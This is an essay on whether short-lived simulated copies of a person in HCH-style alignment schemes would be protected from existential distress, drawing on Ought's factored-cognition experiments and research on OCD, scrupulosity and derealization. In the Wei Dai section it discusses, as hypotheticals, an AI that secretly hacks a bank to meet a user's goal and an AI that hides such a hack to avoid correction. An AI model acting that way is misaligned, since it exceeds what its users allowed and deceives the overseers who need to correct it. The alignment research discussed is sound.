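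Screening looks unusually practical here because a scheme built on copies of Hugh needs only one suitable person and could spend a year looking, whereas a hospital has to screen every nurse it hires. But volunteers may be a poor pool, since selection implies that people who shouldn't think about death and meaning are overrepresented among those most eager to do so.

Some evidence supports training people to think more concretely. White and Wild cite a trial in which practice in concrete thinking reduced depressive symptoms in people with low mood, and *Development and validation of a measure of concrete and abstract thinking* reports that the worries of patients with generalized anxiety disorder became more concrete after cognitive behavioural therapy. Concrete thinking may also have a drawback. *Concrete vs. Abstract Processing in Repetitive Negative Thinking* found that it softened emotional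 reactions but made it harder for people to move their attention away from what they had been looking at. None of these studies tested whether a trained person stays well through thousands of questions about extinction.

Hugh could also pass every test in January and get bad news from home in March. Watkins's review suggests that rumination harms people when they are already low, so a healthy man who becomes low for any reason joins the vulnerable group while he is still facing these questions.

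## The view that short-lived copies would be protected

If a designer saves a simulated Hugh's state on a good morning in January, every copy starts from that morning, does one piece of work and ends, so it never has to get bad news in March. A copy that works for an afternoon can't go through anything as long as the crises of Hume, Mill and Tolstoy. Hume's trouble lasted more than four years, Mill's gloom deepened over months, and Tolstoy's search took about three years.

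If this reset argument is right, it hardly matters whether the exposure account or the vulnerability account is correct, because each copy faces the questions only briefly and the designer has to find a steady, healthy man only once. The 5,000 questions would take a living Hugh 27 years, or 10,000 eight-hour days. 320,000 copies could do the same work in 15-minute episodes, and no copy would remember more than 15 minutes of it.

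Few authors have made this argument about existential distress in particular. Anyone assessing it has to piece it together from claims about how HCH and iterated amplification should work, most of which people made for other reasons. One reader of *Solving math problems by relay*, an account by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans of a 2018 experiment, vaguely recalled that the point of keeping episodes short was to switch AIs off before they had "a chance of evolving in unfriendly directions". Another reader thought it was because collecting many samples of what a person does in ten minutes is much easier than collecting many samples of what a person does in ten years. If short episodes do protect Hugh, that may be largely a side effect.

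### What happens in one episode

*Factored Cognition* (2018), a talk by Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, describes a short episode in detail. Ought, a nonprofit, studied whether people can divide hard thinking into small, mostly independent pieces. In Stuhlmüller's scheme, a person opens a "workspace" that contains one question. They can answer it, write notes, or ask sub-questions, which go to other people in their own workspaces. Each workspace gets perhaps 15 minutes in total, and only questions and answers pass between workspaces.

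Stuhlmüller says this guarantees "no unobserved latent state that is accumulated over time". He wanted other people, and eventually machines, to be able to follow and imitate every step. But growing dread is also a latent state, and someone who reads only Hugh's answers might not notice it. The talk treats the human as "stateless", meaning that the response depends only on what is in the workspace and not on what the person did earlier. Living people aren't stateless, but a simulated copy that always starts from the same saved state comes much closer.

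Rafael Harth, commenting on paulfchristiano's HCH post, points out that HCH is a family of schemes that vary in h, the human, and t, the time each copy gets. The designer chooses both, and choosing h well means screening and training one person before copying him. Proposals for t range from a few minutes to a couple of days, and the reset argument is most convincing when t is small.

Not seeing the whole problem also protects Hugh somewhat. In Stuhlmüller's scheme, a person might apply the same instruction to every item in a list without knowing what the list is about. In the extinction example, one copy could multiply 0.99 by 0.98 by 0.95 without learning that these are humanity's chances of surviving three dangers. The system can also reuse an earlier response when a workspace exactly matches a previous one, so perhaps only one copy would have to face "Does anything matter?" in a given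 wording.

That copy could also decline to answer. Vaniver, who proposed the rule for splitting questions, suggested that a Hugh could report that he didn't know how to make progress. A designer could easily add another permitted reply, such as "This is upsetting me, so please reword it or ask a different copy."

Finally, several copies can answer the same question. Suppose five versions of copy C, each with slightly different wording, estimate the risk from AI. Four calm ones estimate 5% and a frightened one estimates 20%. The mean is 8%, but the median is still 5%, so a designer can use the median to keep the frightened copy from raising the estimate. This works only if most copies stay calm.

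### A tree in place of a long life

Someone who thinks about extinction for ten years retains both their conclusions and the psychological effects of the work. In a tree of copies, each copy passes on only what it writes down. Ideally, the Hugh at the top can use the results of three million years of thought while experiencing only one day's strain.

Alignment researchers often mean the comparison with one long-lived thinker loosely. For their purposes, it would be enough if a large team of ordinary thinkers could match an expert.

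Stuhlmüller thought the hardest problems for such a team would be those that people solve by learning new concepts slowly. His example was a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has solved many easier problems and built up habits and hunches. Someone who sees the book for only 15 minutes has neither, so the team would have to write them down as explicit statements about the terms in the problem. He wasn't entirely sure how to do this. A team can first ask "What approach should we take to this problem?" and spend a lot of effort on the reply, but that helps only if somebody can put a good approach into words.

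Philosophy is probably even harder, because it has no answer key like the one in a textbook. A philosopher who has worked on free will for a decade may sense that an argument is bad long before she can explain why.

### What Ought's experiments found

Ought tried the idea on people first, since the machine learning of the time couldn't do open-ended reasoning. In late 2018, it ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI and similar organizations. In all but one session, participants worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, generally with 90 seconds per workspace (Ought, 2018). A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups solved only a few. The staff noticed that the time limit produced "frantic action" and came to prefer limits on how much each person could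 read and write.

In the relay experiment that same autumn, 103 programmers volunteered to work on 40 mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes on a puzzle before handing the notes and code to someone who had never seen that puzzle. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In 48 hours of total work, the players solved four. One chain included 41 people, and a mistake in one line of code was still there at the end. Goldhaber and Evans caution that the players were inexperienced and spread thinly across the puzzles.

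One player compared the relay to "collaborating with myself across time", which is roughly Hugh's situation. It went best when the previous person had left a clear next step that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. At other times, the player found ten pages of notes and spent the whole ten minutes reading. The player also felt "a lot of pressure" each time. So very short episodes can cause their own stress, even when the subject isn't distressing. Giving Hugh a full day would relieve that pressure but also give him more time to brood.

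In 2019, Ought switched from dividing up the work of answering a question to dividing up the work of checking an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge decides which of two experts is telling the truth about a music review. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions, each of which set up another round for a different judge. One game had run for more than two months, with 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and still had no result. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

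In the next, more modest experiment, Ought (2020) had experts write a short argument for each of 49 claims about film reviews, 24 of which were true. Judges saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. When they saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. With the longest arguments, which averaged about four steps, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. However, the researchers chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results, and three other rules they tried scored between 55% and 67%. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%.

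Judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely, so comparing copies seems to take more than finding a median. The most accurate rule relied on the most sceptical judge at each step. That makes sense for catching false claims, but a rule that used the most extreme estimate of extinction risk would always pick the frightened copy's 20%.

These experiments tested whether small pieces of work can be combined into good answers, and the results were mixed. They can't show whether people stay calm, because the tasks involved almost nothing distressing.

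Ought later built Elicit, an AI research assistant whose design it describes as an implementation of factored cognition. Ought's primer *Factored Cognition*, published after the 2018 talk of the same title, presents small, mostly independent tasks as a way for people to supervise an AI's reasoning as well as its final results. A reader later asked, on the forum where Evans had announced the film-review results, what had happened to the work and what that implied for similar alignment schemes. Researchers were still developing related schemes in 2026, including the interactive-proof approach, despite setbacks such as the failed experiment on detecting deception.

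### What gets lost in small pieces

Wei Dai made the main case against small pieces in a 2018 post, *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, mostly a reply to Christiano. He argues that a good translator knows a great deal that she can't state, and that she can't use most of it if she sees only a few words at a time instead of a whole sentence in context. He thinks the same is true of working out what a person really wants, and of corrigibility, by which he roughly means being helpful to the user while keeping the user in control.

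Christiano had already accepted that dividing tasks would lose some abilities, and he proposed to go on dividing them anyway. One attraction is security, since a person who reads only short messages is harder to manipulate. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", who could respond only to the billion most common queries. (The overseer is the human whose judgments the AI learns from.)

Wei Dai expected this overseer to be too literal and to misread requests without noticing that they were ambiguous. For example, a copy of Hugh with 15 minutes and no context might answer yes to the question "Would a world without suffering be better than this one?" If he knew that his answer would help an AI choose a future for everyone, he might point out that an empty world would also have no suffering.

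Ought's judges made mistakes of this sort. Under one rule for combining judgments, nine false claims were accepted, and in eight of them the judges had failed to notice that some evidence was missing. In one case, the argument showed that a reviewer was excited about a banned film reaching more people. The judges accepted the claim that the reviewer was glad its political message was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

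Christiano thought that a large enough tree could recover some of the lost skill by learning from outside sources, including human experts. Wei Dai replied that the same problem would arise there. If the AI learns from experts in large pieces, it risks corrupting them and then learning their corrupted judgment, but if it learns in small pieces, it misses much of what they know. He saw no clear way to do it safely.

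In the comments, Wei Dai gave the example of an AI whose user asks it to make money. The AI secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that the user would think this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence that designers could probably avoid. He was more concerned with ruling out an AI that hides the hack because it knows the user would correct it.

That is a sensible priority for someone who mainly fears an AI turning against its users. It is less reassuring if the tree is meant to find out what matters, because incompetence could then lead to a wrong answer about what kind of future is good. Wei Dai's argument is also a reason not to make t very small. With only 15 minutes, Hugh stays fresh but may miss the point. He could understand the question much better if he had a month, but he could also become thoroughly miserable. One commenter was unsure whether any middle ground would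 give an overseer enough information to be competent while keeping the system safe.

### The argument in premises

Premises 1 to 3 concern Hugh's distress, and premises 4 to 6 concern his answers.

1. The saved Hugh is healthy, calm and suited to the work, and the designer can confirm this before copying him.
2. These questions take much longer than one episode to seriously distress such a person or damage his judgment.
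3. Nothing that upset one copy affects later copies, either through memory or through what the copies write to one another.

Therefore, distress cannot build up in the copies.

4. Most copies see only pieces that wouldn't upset anyone, and a copy that does get an upsetting question can decline it without the tree losing the answer.
5. If distress changes a copy's answer anyway, comparing it with other copies' answers will reveal the change.
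6. Many short episodes, joined in a tree, can produce answers as good as those one person would reach by thinking calmly for a long time.

Therefore, the tree's answers are reliable, and the designer gives up nothing important by keeping the episodes short.

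## Obsessive doubt about existence and about right and wrong

The reset argument assumes that a steady person needs much longer than one episode to become seriously distressed by a hard question. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) become distressed almost as soon as a question about reality or guilt occurs to them, and trying to answer it makes them worse. About 1–2% of people have OCD at some point in their lives, according to *Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a case study. A designer could try to screen out people with the disorder, but this might not be enough, because healthy volunteers show part of the same pattern after about 15 minutes in a laboratory.

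### How the loop works

An obsession is an unwanted thought, image or urge that keeps returning, and a compulsion is something a person feels driven to do in response. Doubt is central to many cases. According to *Case Report: Doubts and Pre-occupations About Being Transgender*, psychiatrists have recognized this kind of doubt since at least 1875, when Henri Legrand du Saulle published a book about *la folie du doute*, "the madness of doubt".

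Harrison, Pujol and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Correlates of Moral Sensitivity in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, summarize the usual cognitive model. It starts with intrusive thoughts of a kind that most people have and forget. Ben, who spends an hour and a half every morning checking his stove and locks, might have started like this:

1. On his way out, he thinks, "What if I left the gas on?"
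2. He takes the thought as a warning. If the building burned down, it would be his fault for ignoring it.
3. He goes back and looks. The stove is off, and he feels better.
4. The relief teaches him to check whenever he has that thought. Because he always checks, he never finds out that he could have left without looking. The next morning the doubt is stronger.

Someone without OCD might have the same thought and catch the bus anyway. The difference is mostly in the second step, where Ben has an inflated sense of responsibility. Another common mistake at that step is moral thought-action fusion, which means treating having a terrible thought as morally equivalent to acting on it.

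Responsibility seems to matter more to these patients than danger does. Mancini and Gangemi (2015), in *Deontological guilt and Obsessive-Compulsive disorder*, cite evidence that patients worry much less about a danger such as a gas explosion when preventing it is someone else's job, however likely the explosion is. A Hugh who believes that his answer will decide the future of humanity may therefore worry more. It might help to tell him, truthfully, that other copies of him are answering the same question.

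### When the doubt is about existence

Fred Penzel, a psychologist, quotes three people with existential obsessions in *To Be Or Not To Be, That Is The Obsession* (2013). Steve, a 26-year-old programmer, thinks all day about whether life has a purpose and how nobody will remember him. Kristin, 34, can't get rid of the idea that she is dreaming or in a coma, and is terrified that her husband and children might not be real. Marty, a 19-year-old student, spends hours in front of the mirror wondering whether the person he sees is really him.

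*To Be or Not to Be—That Is the Obsession* (Abramowitz, Juel and colleagues, 2026) sorts existential obsessions into four kinds: metaphysical, thanatological, ontological and deterministic. Thanatological obsessions are about death, and deterministic ones are about whether anyone has free will. Metaphysical and ontological obsessions cover doubts about reality and about one's own existence or identity. The paper explains all four with the established models of OCD.

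In Kristin's case, the loop might begin with a passing thought that life feels like a dream. She decides that a good mother would need to be sure her children were real, so she looks for a proof. She finds an argument that seems to work and relaxes. Then she wonders whether she could have dreamt the argument too. Penzel writes that answers to obsessive questions may last a few minutes before newer doubts replace them.

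Unlike Ben, who can look at his stove, Kristin can't look at anything that would settle her question, because she could be dreaming that too. According to PESI UK's clinician's guide *How Do I Know Who I Am?*, existential obsessions share this feeling of being unable to verify something.

Philosophers ask the same questions, so a clinician can learn little from the content alone. Penzel's main test is whether the person can stop thinking about the question. Most people can leave a philosophy class and think about something else, but people with existential OCD typically spend hours on the question and may become very anxious or depressed. Clinicians also look for compulsions, which may be entirely mental, such as analysing the thought over and over. The doubts are also unwanted and feel alien to the person. By these tests, Hume doesn't seem obsessive, because he could stop to play backgammon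 and returned to his arguments out of curiosity.

These tests would be harder to apply to Hugh. His job requires him to spend hours on such questions, and he didn't choose them. If he went over an argument for the fifth time, an observer might not be able to tell whether he was being careful or had become stuck. It would help to know whether he wanted to stop and couldn't, and whether the fifth time had added anything new.

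Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how common existential obsessions are. NOCD, a company that sells OCD treatment, says on its page *Existential OCD* that 29.6% of people with the disorder have them, but doesn't name the study behind the figure. If the figure were right, between 0.3% and 0.6% of people would have such thoughts as part of OCD at some point, and for many of them these thoughts wouldn't be the main problem. Abramowitz and colleagues call these obsessions understudied and ask for better assessment tools, tests of the proposed mechanisms, and treatment trials.

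In a related clinical study, Chawla, Menzies and Menzies (2022) gave 48 people seeking treatment for OCD questionnaires about death, meaninglessness, isolation, identity and guilt. *Existential concerns in OCD with aggressive and sexual obsessions* reports that all five concerns correlated with more severe OCD overall. According to Simply Psychology's summary of the study, anxiety about death correlated at 0.65 with aggressive obsessions, such as a fear of killing someone, and at 0.28 with sexual obsessions, which correlated more strongly with guilt (0.55), meaninglessness (0.45) and concerns about identity (0.45).

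This fits the idea that a fear of death or meaninglessness can lie behind an obsession that seems to be about something else. But the study measured everything at one time, and having OCD for years could easily make someone feel guilty or doubt that life has a point. Also, with only 48 people, a measured correlation of 0.28 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to 0.5. The study is about aggressive and sexual obsessions, so we can learn little from it about people like Kristin.

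### What repeated checking does to confidence

The last step of the loop, in which checking strengthens the doubt, has much better evidence. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, van den Hout and Kindt (2003) tested it on healthy people using an on-screen cartoon of a six-ring gas stove. In each round, participants turned three rings on, turned them off again, and checked that they were off. After the first round, they reported which rings they had just checked, how sure they were, and how vivid and detailed the memory was.

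One group then went on checking the stove, with different rings each time, while the other checked a set of light bulbs. After about 20 rounds, both groups checked the stove one last time and answered the same questions as before. People who had kept checking the stove remembered the right rings about as well as before, but they trusted their memory much less and described it as less vivid and detailed. The light-bulb group showed no such drop. The result held in two experiments, with 39 and 40 people, and in a third, with 40, that left out the first set of questions in case they had made the light-bulb group more alert.

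Van den Hout and Kindt's explanation is that checking becomes routine. A person who has checked the same thing many times stops noticing what it looks like, and the latest check leaves a vague memory that is hard to tell from the earlier ones. The person then takes this vagueness as a sign that they might not have checked properly.

Later work supports the view that repeated checking mainly damages confidence, but suggests that it also does a little damage to memory. *OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017) pooled 28 experiments of this type with more than 1,600 participants. Confidence fell by about 0.89 standard deviations more in people who kept checking the same thing than in people who checked something else. In the 17 experiments with usable data on accuracy, accuracy fell too, by about 0.34 standard deviations. Only three of the 17 had found a significant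 drop individually, probably because most were too small to detect one.

The experiments don't require anyone to be anxious. In *Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence* (2013), using the stove over and over also made people distrust their memory. In *Check, check, double check*, Toffolo, van den Hout and colleagues (2016) tried the task on a real kitchen stove and sink, and concluded that memories may become less vivid and detailed each time someone checks repeatedly. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, a review, reports that when experimenters lowered people's confidence in their memory, those people felt more doubt and stronger urges to check, which completes the loop between checking and doubt.

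The version of the task in the 2017 paper takes about 15 minutes, the same length as one workspace in Stuhlmüller's scheme. So at least one harmful effect of going over the same thing can develop in healthy people within a single short episode. The effect is mild, and no participant developed OCD. It also concerns memory for stove knobs. The review mentions replications with purely mental checks, but it is a guess that a person who rereads an argument 20 times loses confidence in it for the same reason.

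If the guess is right, it would affect what Hugh writes down. Confidence is part of the answer when the question is how likely something is. A designer who gave more weight to the copies that sounded most confident might end up favouring those that had checked their work least.

### Scrupulosity and unlimited stakes

In *Clean Hands?*, the philosophers Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) characterize scrupulosity as a form of OCD with three features: perfectionism, chronic doubt that can't tolerate uncertainty, and moral thought-action fusion. Two of their cases appear in Noell Birondo's review (2020). One man, worried that a cashier might have undercharged him, checked his receipts item by item at home and kept some for months, hoping the urge to check would fade. A woman whose parents took her to museums thought the people in the paintings were graven images, which her religion forbade,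 so she looked at the frames while pretending to look at the art.

Undercharging by a shop is a small matter. Scrupulosity becomes harder to argue with when the stakes are enormous, as they would be for Hugh. Suppose he has written an answer that an AI will use to choose humanity's future, and he thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a disastrous mistake. Checking it takes an hour. If there is a mistake, each check has an even chance of finding it. He would give H hours of work to prevent the disaster. The nth check then cuts the remaining risk by 1/1,000 divided by 2ⁿ, so

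value of the nth check = H / (1,000 × 2ⁿ) hours.

If H is a million hours, the first check is worth 500 hours, the ninth about two, and the tenth slightly less than the hour it takes, so he should stop after nine. If H is a billion times larger, he should stop after 39 checks, about a week's work. If the harm is unlimited, every check is worth infinitely more than the hour it takes, however small the remaining risk, and he should never hand in the answer.

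Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, has the same structure. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying. But if the number is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth, multiplied by that many deaths, outweighs five dollars, so someone who decides by expected value seems to have to pay.

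Most people who hear this feel sure that they shouldn't pay and then look for the flaw in the argument. One proposal is to cap how bad any outcome can count as being, but then a disaster near the cap can grow much larger without counting for much more. Another is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but any cutoff seems arbitrary, and many tiny risks can add up to a large one. A scrupulous person's problem is different in practice. They comply, and the demand comes back, because complying the first time didn't make the next thought less alarming.

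Hugh could also notice that delay carries a tiny chance of unlimited harm, since someone might desperately need his answer on the day he spends making the 40th check. Then handing in the answer and holding it back both look infinitely bad, and he can't use expected value to choose between them. The argument for endless checking is weak because it works equally well against checking, but a frightened person tends to consider only one side of it.

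Religious authorities have long dealt with this kind of worry. First Things' *Clean Hands*, a review of Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong's book, opens with a ruling by the American rabbi Moshe Feinstein that a person may play ball for a living despite the danger of serious injury. Feinstein cited a Talmudic precedent about fruit pickers who might fall from high branches. A risk that is a normal part of earning a living isn't excessive, so nobody has to avoid it. The ruling relies on what reasonable people already do rather than on a probability threshold, and people without OCD judge the risk of leaving the house in roughly the same way. This approach is less helpful for questions about the fate of humanity, because there is no normal practice to follow.

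### Whether scrupulous judgments deserve trust

Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong think that a scrupulous judgment may not be a moral judgment. A moral judgment should respond to the morally relevant features of a situation, such as who might get hurt and how likely that is. They argue that anxiety, at least in people with OCD, "makes people focus on what will legitimate or reduce their anxiety". Pei-hua Huang explains in a review that such people tend to fix on a narrow set of concerns and have trouble turning to more important ones. They hold themselves to unrealistic standards and mistake moral ideals for minimum requirements. The woman in the museum may have been trying to avoid a sin, but she was also trying to avoid anxiety, and looking at the frames was enough to relieve it.

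This suggests a test. A designer could change a morally relevant fact, such as the number of people at risk, and see whether the person's answer changes. The designer could then keep the facts the same, let the person calm down, and ask again. If the answer changes only when the person is calmer, it reflected their anxiety.

In *Moral Anxiety*, the philosopher Charlie Kurth defends a kind of anxiety that this argument might seem to condemn, the unease people feel when they face a new or difficult moral decision. It helps them see that the decision matters and prompts them to reflect and gather information. It would also be worrying if Hugh felt nothing while deciding the fate of humanity. Kurth acknowledges that other philosophers question whether people do better when they are anxious. His view is compatible with the book's if anxiety is useful for starting an inquiry but harmful when it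 determines the conclusion.

Hubacher Haerle, in *Is OCD Epistemically Irrational?*, raises the more awkward objection that some people with OCD follow the rules of good inquiry too well, if anything, rather than jumping to conclusions or ignoring evidence. His main cases are people with sexual obsessions, who keep looking for evidence about a doubt that evidence can't easily settle. It would be odd to dismiss their judgment because they were too careful. One reply is that people can gather evidence impeccably and still demand far too much of it before they make up their minds. They can also overestimate their chances of reaching the certainty they want, and continue an inquiry that has no prospect of providing it.

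Martin Luther and Ignatius of Loyola are harder cases. According to Birondo's review, Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong think that both men showed strong signs of scrupulosity, but never explain why they were devout rather than ill. Even if Luther was ill, his criticisms of the Church might have been correct. Anxiety can drive a person to a true conclusion that calmer people had no motive to look for. So the origin of a scrupulous judgment is a reason to check it independently, but doesn't prove it wrong.

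Huang objects to the book's account of treatment. Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong would justify treating a reluctant patient by pointing to contradictions in the patient's own moral beliefs, so that the therapist doesn't have to impose any. Huang replies that most people have conflicting moral beliefs and nobody thinks they need treatment for it. The therapist must therefore be relying on some outside standard, probably about how much anxiety is too much. A designer who screened out scrupulous people would also be relying on an outside standard, because the designer would have decided how much a good person worries about ethics before asking Hugh anything about it.

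### How patients answer moral dilemmas

To test whether people with OCD respond differently to moral dilemmas, Mancini and Gangemi gave four dilemmas to 20 patients with OCD, 20 patients with anxiety disorders and 20 healthy people. In one of them, a Ferris wheel is about to crush five tourists, and pulling a lever would save them but kill three other people. The patients with OCD chose to do nothing in 78% of the dilemmas, compared with 42% for the anxious patients and 31% for the healthy group. The difference remained after adjusting for depression. All three groups answered similarly when the choice was harmless, like cancelling an order for books.

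Mancini and Gangemi think these patients are trying to avoid "deontological" guilt, which comes from breaking a moral rule whether or not anyone gets hurt, whereas altruistic guilt is about someone else's suffering. They tested the idea on 70 healthy people, randomly assigned to an exercise meant to bring on deontological guilt or to a comparison exercise. Those who did the guilt exercise more often chose to do nothing. For Hugh, this second experiment matters more than the first, because healthy people can feel guilty for a while even when screening has ruled out a disorder.

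A larger study found no difference in how people with and without OCD answered moral dilemmas. Harrison and colleagues scanned the brains of 73 patients with OCD and 73 matched controls while they answered 24 dilemmas. In one, a man must decide whether to smother his crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find him and his neighbours. On the study's measure of how often people accepted breaking the usual moral rule, patients averaged 24.6% and controls 25.9%. The patients did have more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that earlier studies had linked to OCD.

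Several things could explain the conflict. Harrison and colleagues went through the dilemmas with participants for about an hour beforehand, then gave them four seconds to respond, which left little time for scruples. Nearly all of their patients were taking medication, while Mancini and Gangemi recruited theirs before treatment began. The 78% could also be partly due to chance in a small sample. In *Obsessive compulsive disorder is associated with less of a distinction between specific acts of omission and commission* (2010), people who said they had OCD distinguished less than others between causing harm and allowing it when the scenario involved washing or checking. In other scenarios, OCD wasn't related to a preference for doing nothing. That would fit the view that the disorder mainly distorts judgment about whatever a person is obsessed with.

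It would also be a mistake to pick a scrupulous Hugh for his honesty. Panasiti, Mancini and colleagues (2026), in *Deontological Guilt Differentially Affects Moral Behaviour*, had 20 people with OCD and 20 without it play a card game in which they could lie for money. In one condition, an angry, disgusted face reproached them whenever they lied. Among people without OCD, those who felt more deontological guilt in response to such faces told fewer selfish lies, whereas among people with OCD, those who felt more of it told more. Panasiti and colleagues suggest that people with OCD may take the guilt as proof that they are bad and behave accordingly. The groups were small, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who feel more guilt behave better.

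### Treatment by leaving the question open

The standard psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, a form of cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients deliberately face the thoughts or situations that frighten them, without performing the compulsions that would relieve the fear. Over time the thoughts usually become less frightening, and patients learn that they can live with the uncertainty.

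The exercises for existential obsessions can sound perverse. Penzel has patients put up signs at home that read "Nothing is real", or write out a feared sentence 25 times a day until it bores them. They may record themselves stating that the frightening thought is true and listen to the recording several times a day, or watch a film like *Inception*. They must not analyse the thought, argue with it, look up articles that disprove it, or discuss it with others. He also asks them to accept that their questions have no real answers.

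Penzel writes as a clinician and extends findings about OCD in general to existential obsessions. Not everyone agrees that learning to tolerate uncertainty is the right aim. The Doubt Illusion (2026), a blog by supporters of a rival treatment called inference-based therapy, argues that OCD was never about uncertainty. Their therapy concentrates on the reasoning that produced the doubt, which might suit someone like Hugh better because he wouldn't have to give up reasoning about the subject. *Phenomenological Considerations of the World of the Obsessive Patient* offers another option, borrowed from Kierkegaard, in which certainty rests on commitment instead of evidence, and the therapist supports what matters to the patient while the doubts remain.

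Response prevention rules out almost everything a deliberator does all day. Hugh's job is to analyse a thought, argue with it, read about it and discuss it. If he had existential OCD, doing that job would mean performing his compulsions. HCH would make this worse by giving him an unlimited supply of copies of himself to ask for reassurance, all with the same doubts. They could pass the question "Are you sure the world is real?" down the tree indefinitely without settling it.

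The treatment doesn't depend on the questions being unanswerable. A philosopher could fairly object that the therapist gives up on them too early, since it isn't obvious that questions about free will or meaning have no answers, and certainly no one should refuse to think about the chance of human extinction this century. But Kristin needs to stop looking for a proof that her children are real, even if some philosopher has one, because it would help her for a few minutes at most.

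A healthy Hugh could borrow part of the method without giving up his job. He could decide in advance how long to spend on a question and how many times to check the answer, write down his best estimate and how unsure he is, and hand it in without reopening it. "I don't know, but probably not" would have to be an acceptable reply. Patients get used to a frightening thought by facing it repeatedly over days or weeks, which a copy that remembers nothing couldn't do. The rule would sometimes make Hugh stop just before he found a serious mistake. A designer could reduce that risk by having someone else check the answer, preferably someone who doesn't share Hugh's worries.

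## Feelings of unreality and skeptical or simulation arguments

Kristin can't stop asking whether her husband and children are real, though they may look just as they always did. For people with depersonalization/derealization disorder, by contrast, the world or their own self has started to feel wrong. *Depersonalization/Derealization Disorder*, by the psychiatrist David Spiegel, describes patients who feel like robots or like outside observers of their own lives. Others feel as if they are in a dream or behind a glass wall, and objects may look flat or the wrong size. Patients know that these are only feelings, which distinguishes the disorder from psychosis, but knowing this doesn't always reassure them. Some fear that they have brain damage, and some obsess about whether they exist or keep checking whether what they see is real.

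Brief feelings of unreality are common. Estimates of how many people have them at least once range from about 25% to 75%, probably because researchers have asked about them in very different ways. Only about 1–2% of people ever meet the criteria for depersonalization-derealization disorder, which require that the feelings persist or recur and cause serious distress or disrupt the person's life. Severe stress often brings on the disorder, and many patients suffered emotional abuse or neglect as children. Work stress, anxiety, depression and drugs such as marijuana and ketamine can set off episodes. The disorder starts at 16 on average, and only 5% of cases begin after 25. A designer who chose a 45-year-old Hugh with no history of the disorder would avoid most of the risk, unless the work itself could cause it in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

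Philosophers have long argued that the world might be a dream, and some now argue that it might be a computer simulation. Such an argument might make the world feel unreal to someone who takes it seriously. Or the feeling might come first, and the person might use the argument to make sense of it.

### Patients who doubted like philosophers

*The psychopathology of metaphysics* (Billon, 2024) recounts a case that the French doctor Benjamin Ball published in 1883, of a man who doubted that he and the things around him were real. The man said that objects kept the same forms and colours and behaved normally, but that they seemed strange to him and the whole world was like "a gigantic hallucination". Ball called him a "metaphysician doubter" and remarked that the man was unknowingly repeating the ideas of the great philosophers, though unlike Descartes he couldn't get as far as "I think, therefore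 I am".

One might suspect that such patients had simply read too much philosophy. Another French doctor, Hesnard, looked for this in all his patients and wrote in 1909 that he had never found it. Pierre Janet, who was both a doctor and a philosopher, followed some people with the condition for two or three decades. After seeing many of them, he wrote, one sadly comes to wonder whether philosophical speculation is a disease of the human mind. (Billon doubts that he meant it.)

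These are doctors' impressions of their own patients from more than a century ago, and Billon doesn't say how Hesnard checked. Someone can also brood for years on whether life is a dream without having read Descartes. Still, the cases make it hard to believe that the feeling requires reading philosophy.

The comparisons patients use have also changed over time. One of Janet's patients said that she and the objects around her seemed to be nothing but a dream, whereas patients now often mention computer simulations or *The Matrix*. This fits the vulnerability account, which holds that the feeling stays much the same while its content comes from the surrounding culture. One patient writes that the simulation hypothesis is a fun little theory for most people, but people with derealization constantly have to tell themselves not to pursue it.

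A feeling of unreality can also lead to a belief that outlasts it. *When Things Feel Unreal, Is That a Delusion or an Insight?*, in Scientific American, describes a 1981 drug trip that left its writer convinced that existence was the fever dream of an insane god. For months the world seemed flimsy to him, like a screen with images on it. The feelings have since lost their power over him, but he says that "their intellectual aftereffects linger". If Hugh had once had a similar experience, he could truthfully report no current symptoms and still hold an opinion that came from earlier ones.

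### Whether the cases count against the arguments

Billon thinks that these patients can help settle a philosophical dispute. Many philosophers hold that perception only shows us how things appear, and that physics only describes what things do. For example, physicists define an electron's charge by how charged things affect one another, and don't say what charge is in itself. On this view, the world as we know it is a structure of relations, and a detailed enough computer simulation could have the same structure. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts much of this but doesn't find it alarming. He argues that tables and apples in a simulation would still do everything we expect of them, so they would be real enough.

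Against this, Billon points out that the patients still perceive the structure. They see where things are and how those things behave, and researchers who tested them found normal perception and movement, with at most subtle problems of attention. Yet one patient, coming out of an episode, was reminded that there was "a real substrate" to what had seemed like a dream. Billon infers that these patients have lost a sense that things have substance. This sense is part of ordinary experience, but most people never notice it because they never lose it.

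If our ordinary sense that the world is real were an illusion, people with the disorder would see the world more accurately than everyone else, which Billon finds very hard to believe. Perception is a finely tuned system, and the disorder is a malfunction of it. Swapping two wires in a radio would almost certainly ruin the reception rather than pick up hidden stations. He therefore concludes that we should trust our ordinary sense that the world is real.

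He separately replies to Chalmers that these patients already experience something like a world of mere structure, and they don't find it real enough. People with Cotard delusion, which clinicians usually regard as the delusional version of the disorder, go further and say outright that they or the things around them do not exist.

The inference about ordinary experience is fairly persuasive if the patients really are missing something. Billon mentions the philosopher Dub, who instead explains the disorder by an added emotion of unreality. If Dub is right, ordinary experience may contain nothing special for the patients to lose.

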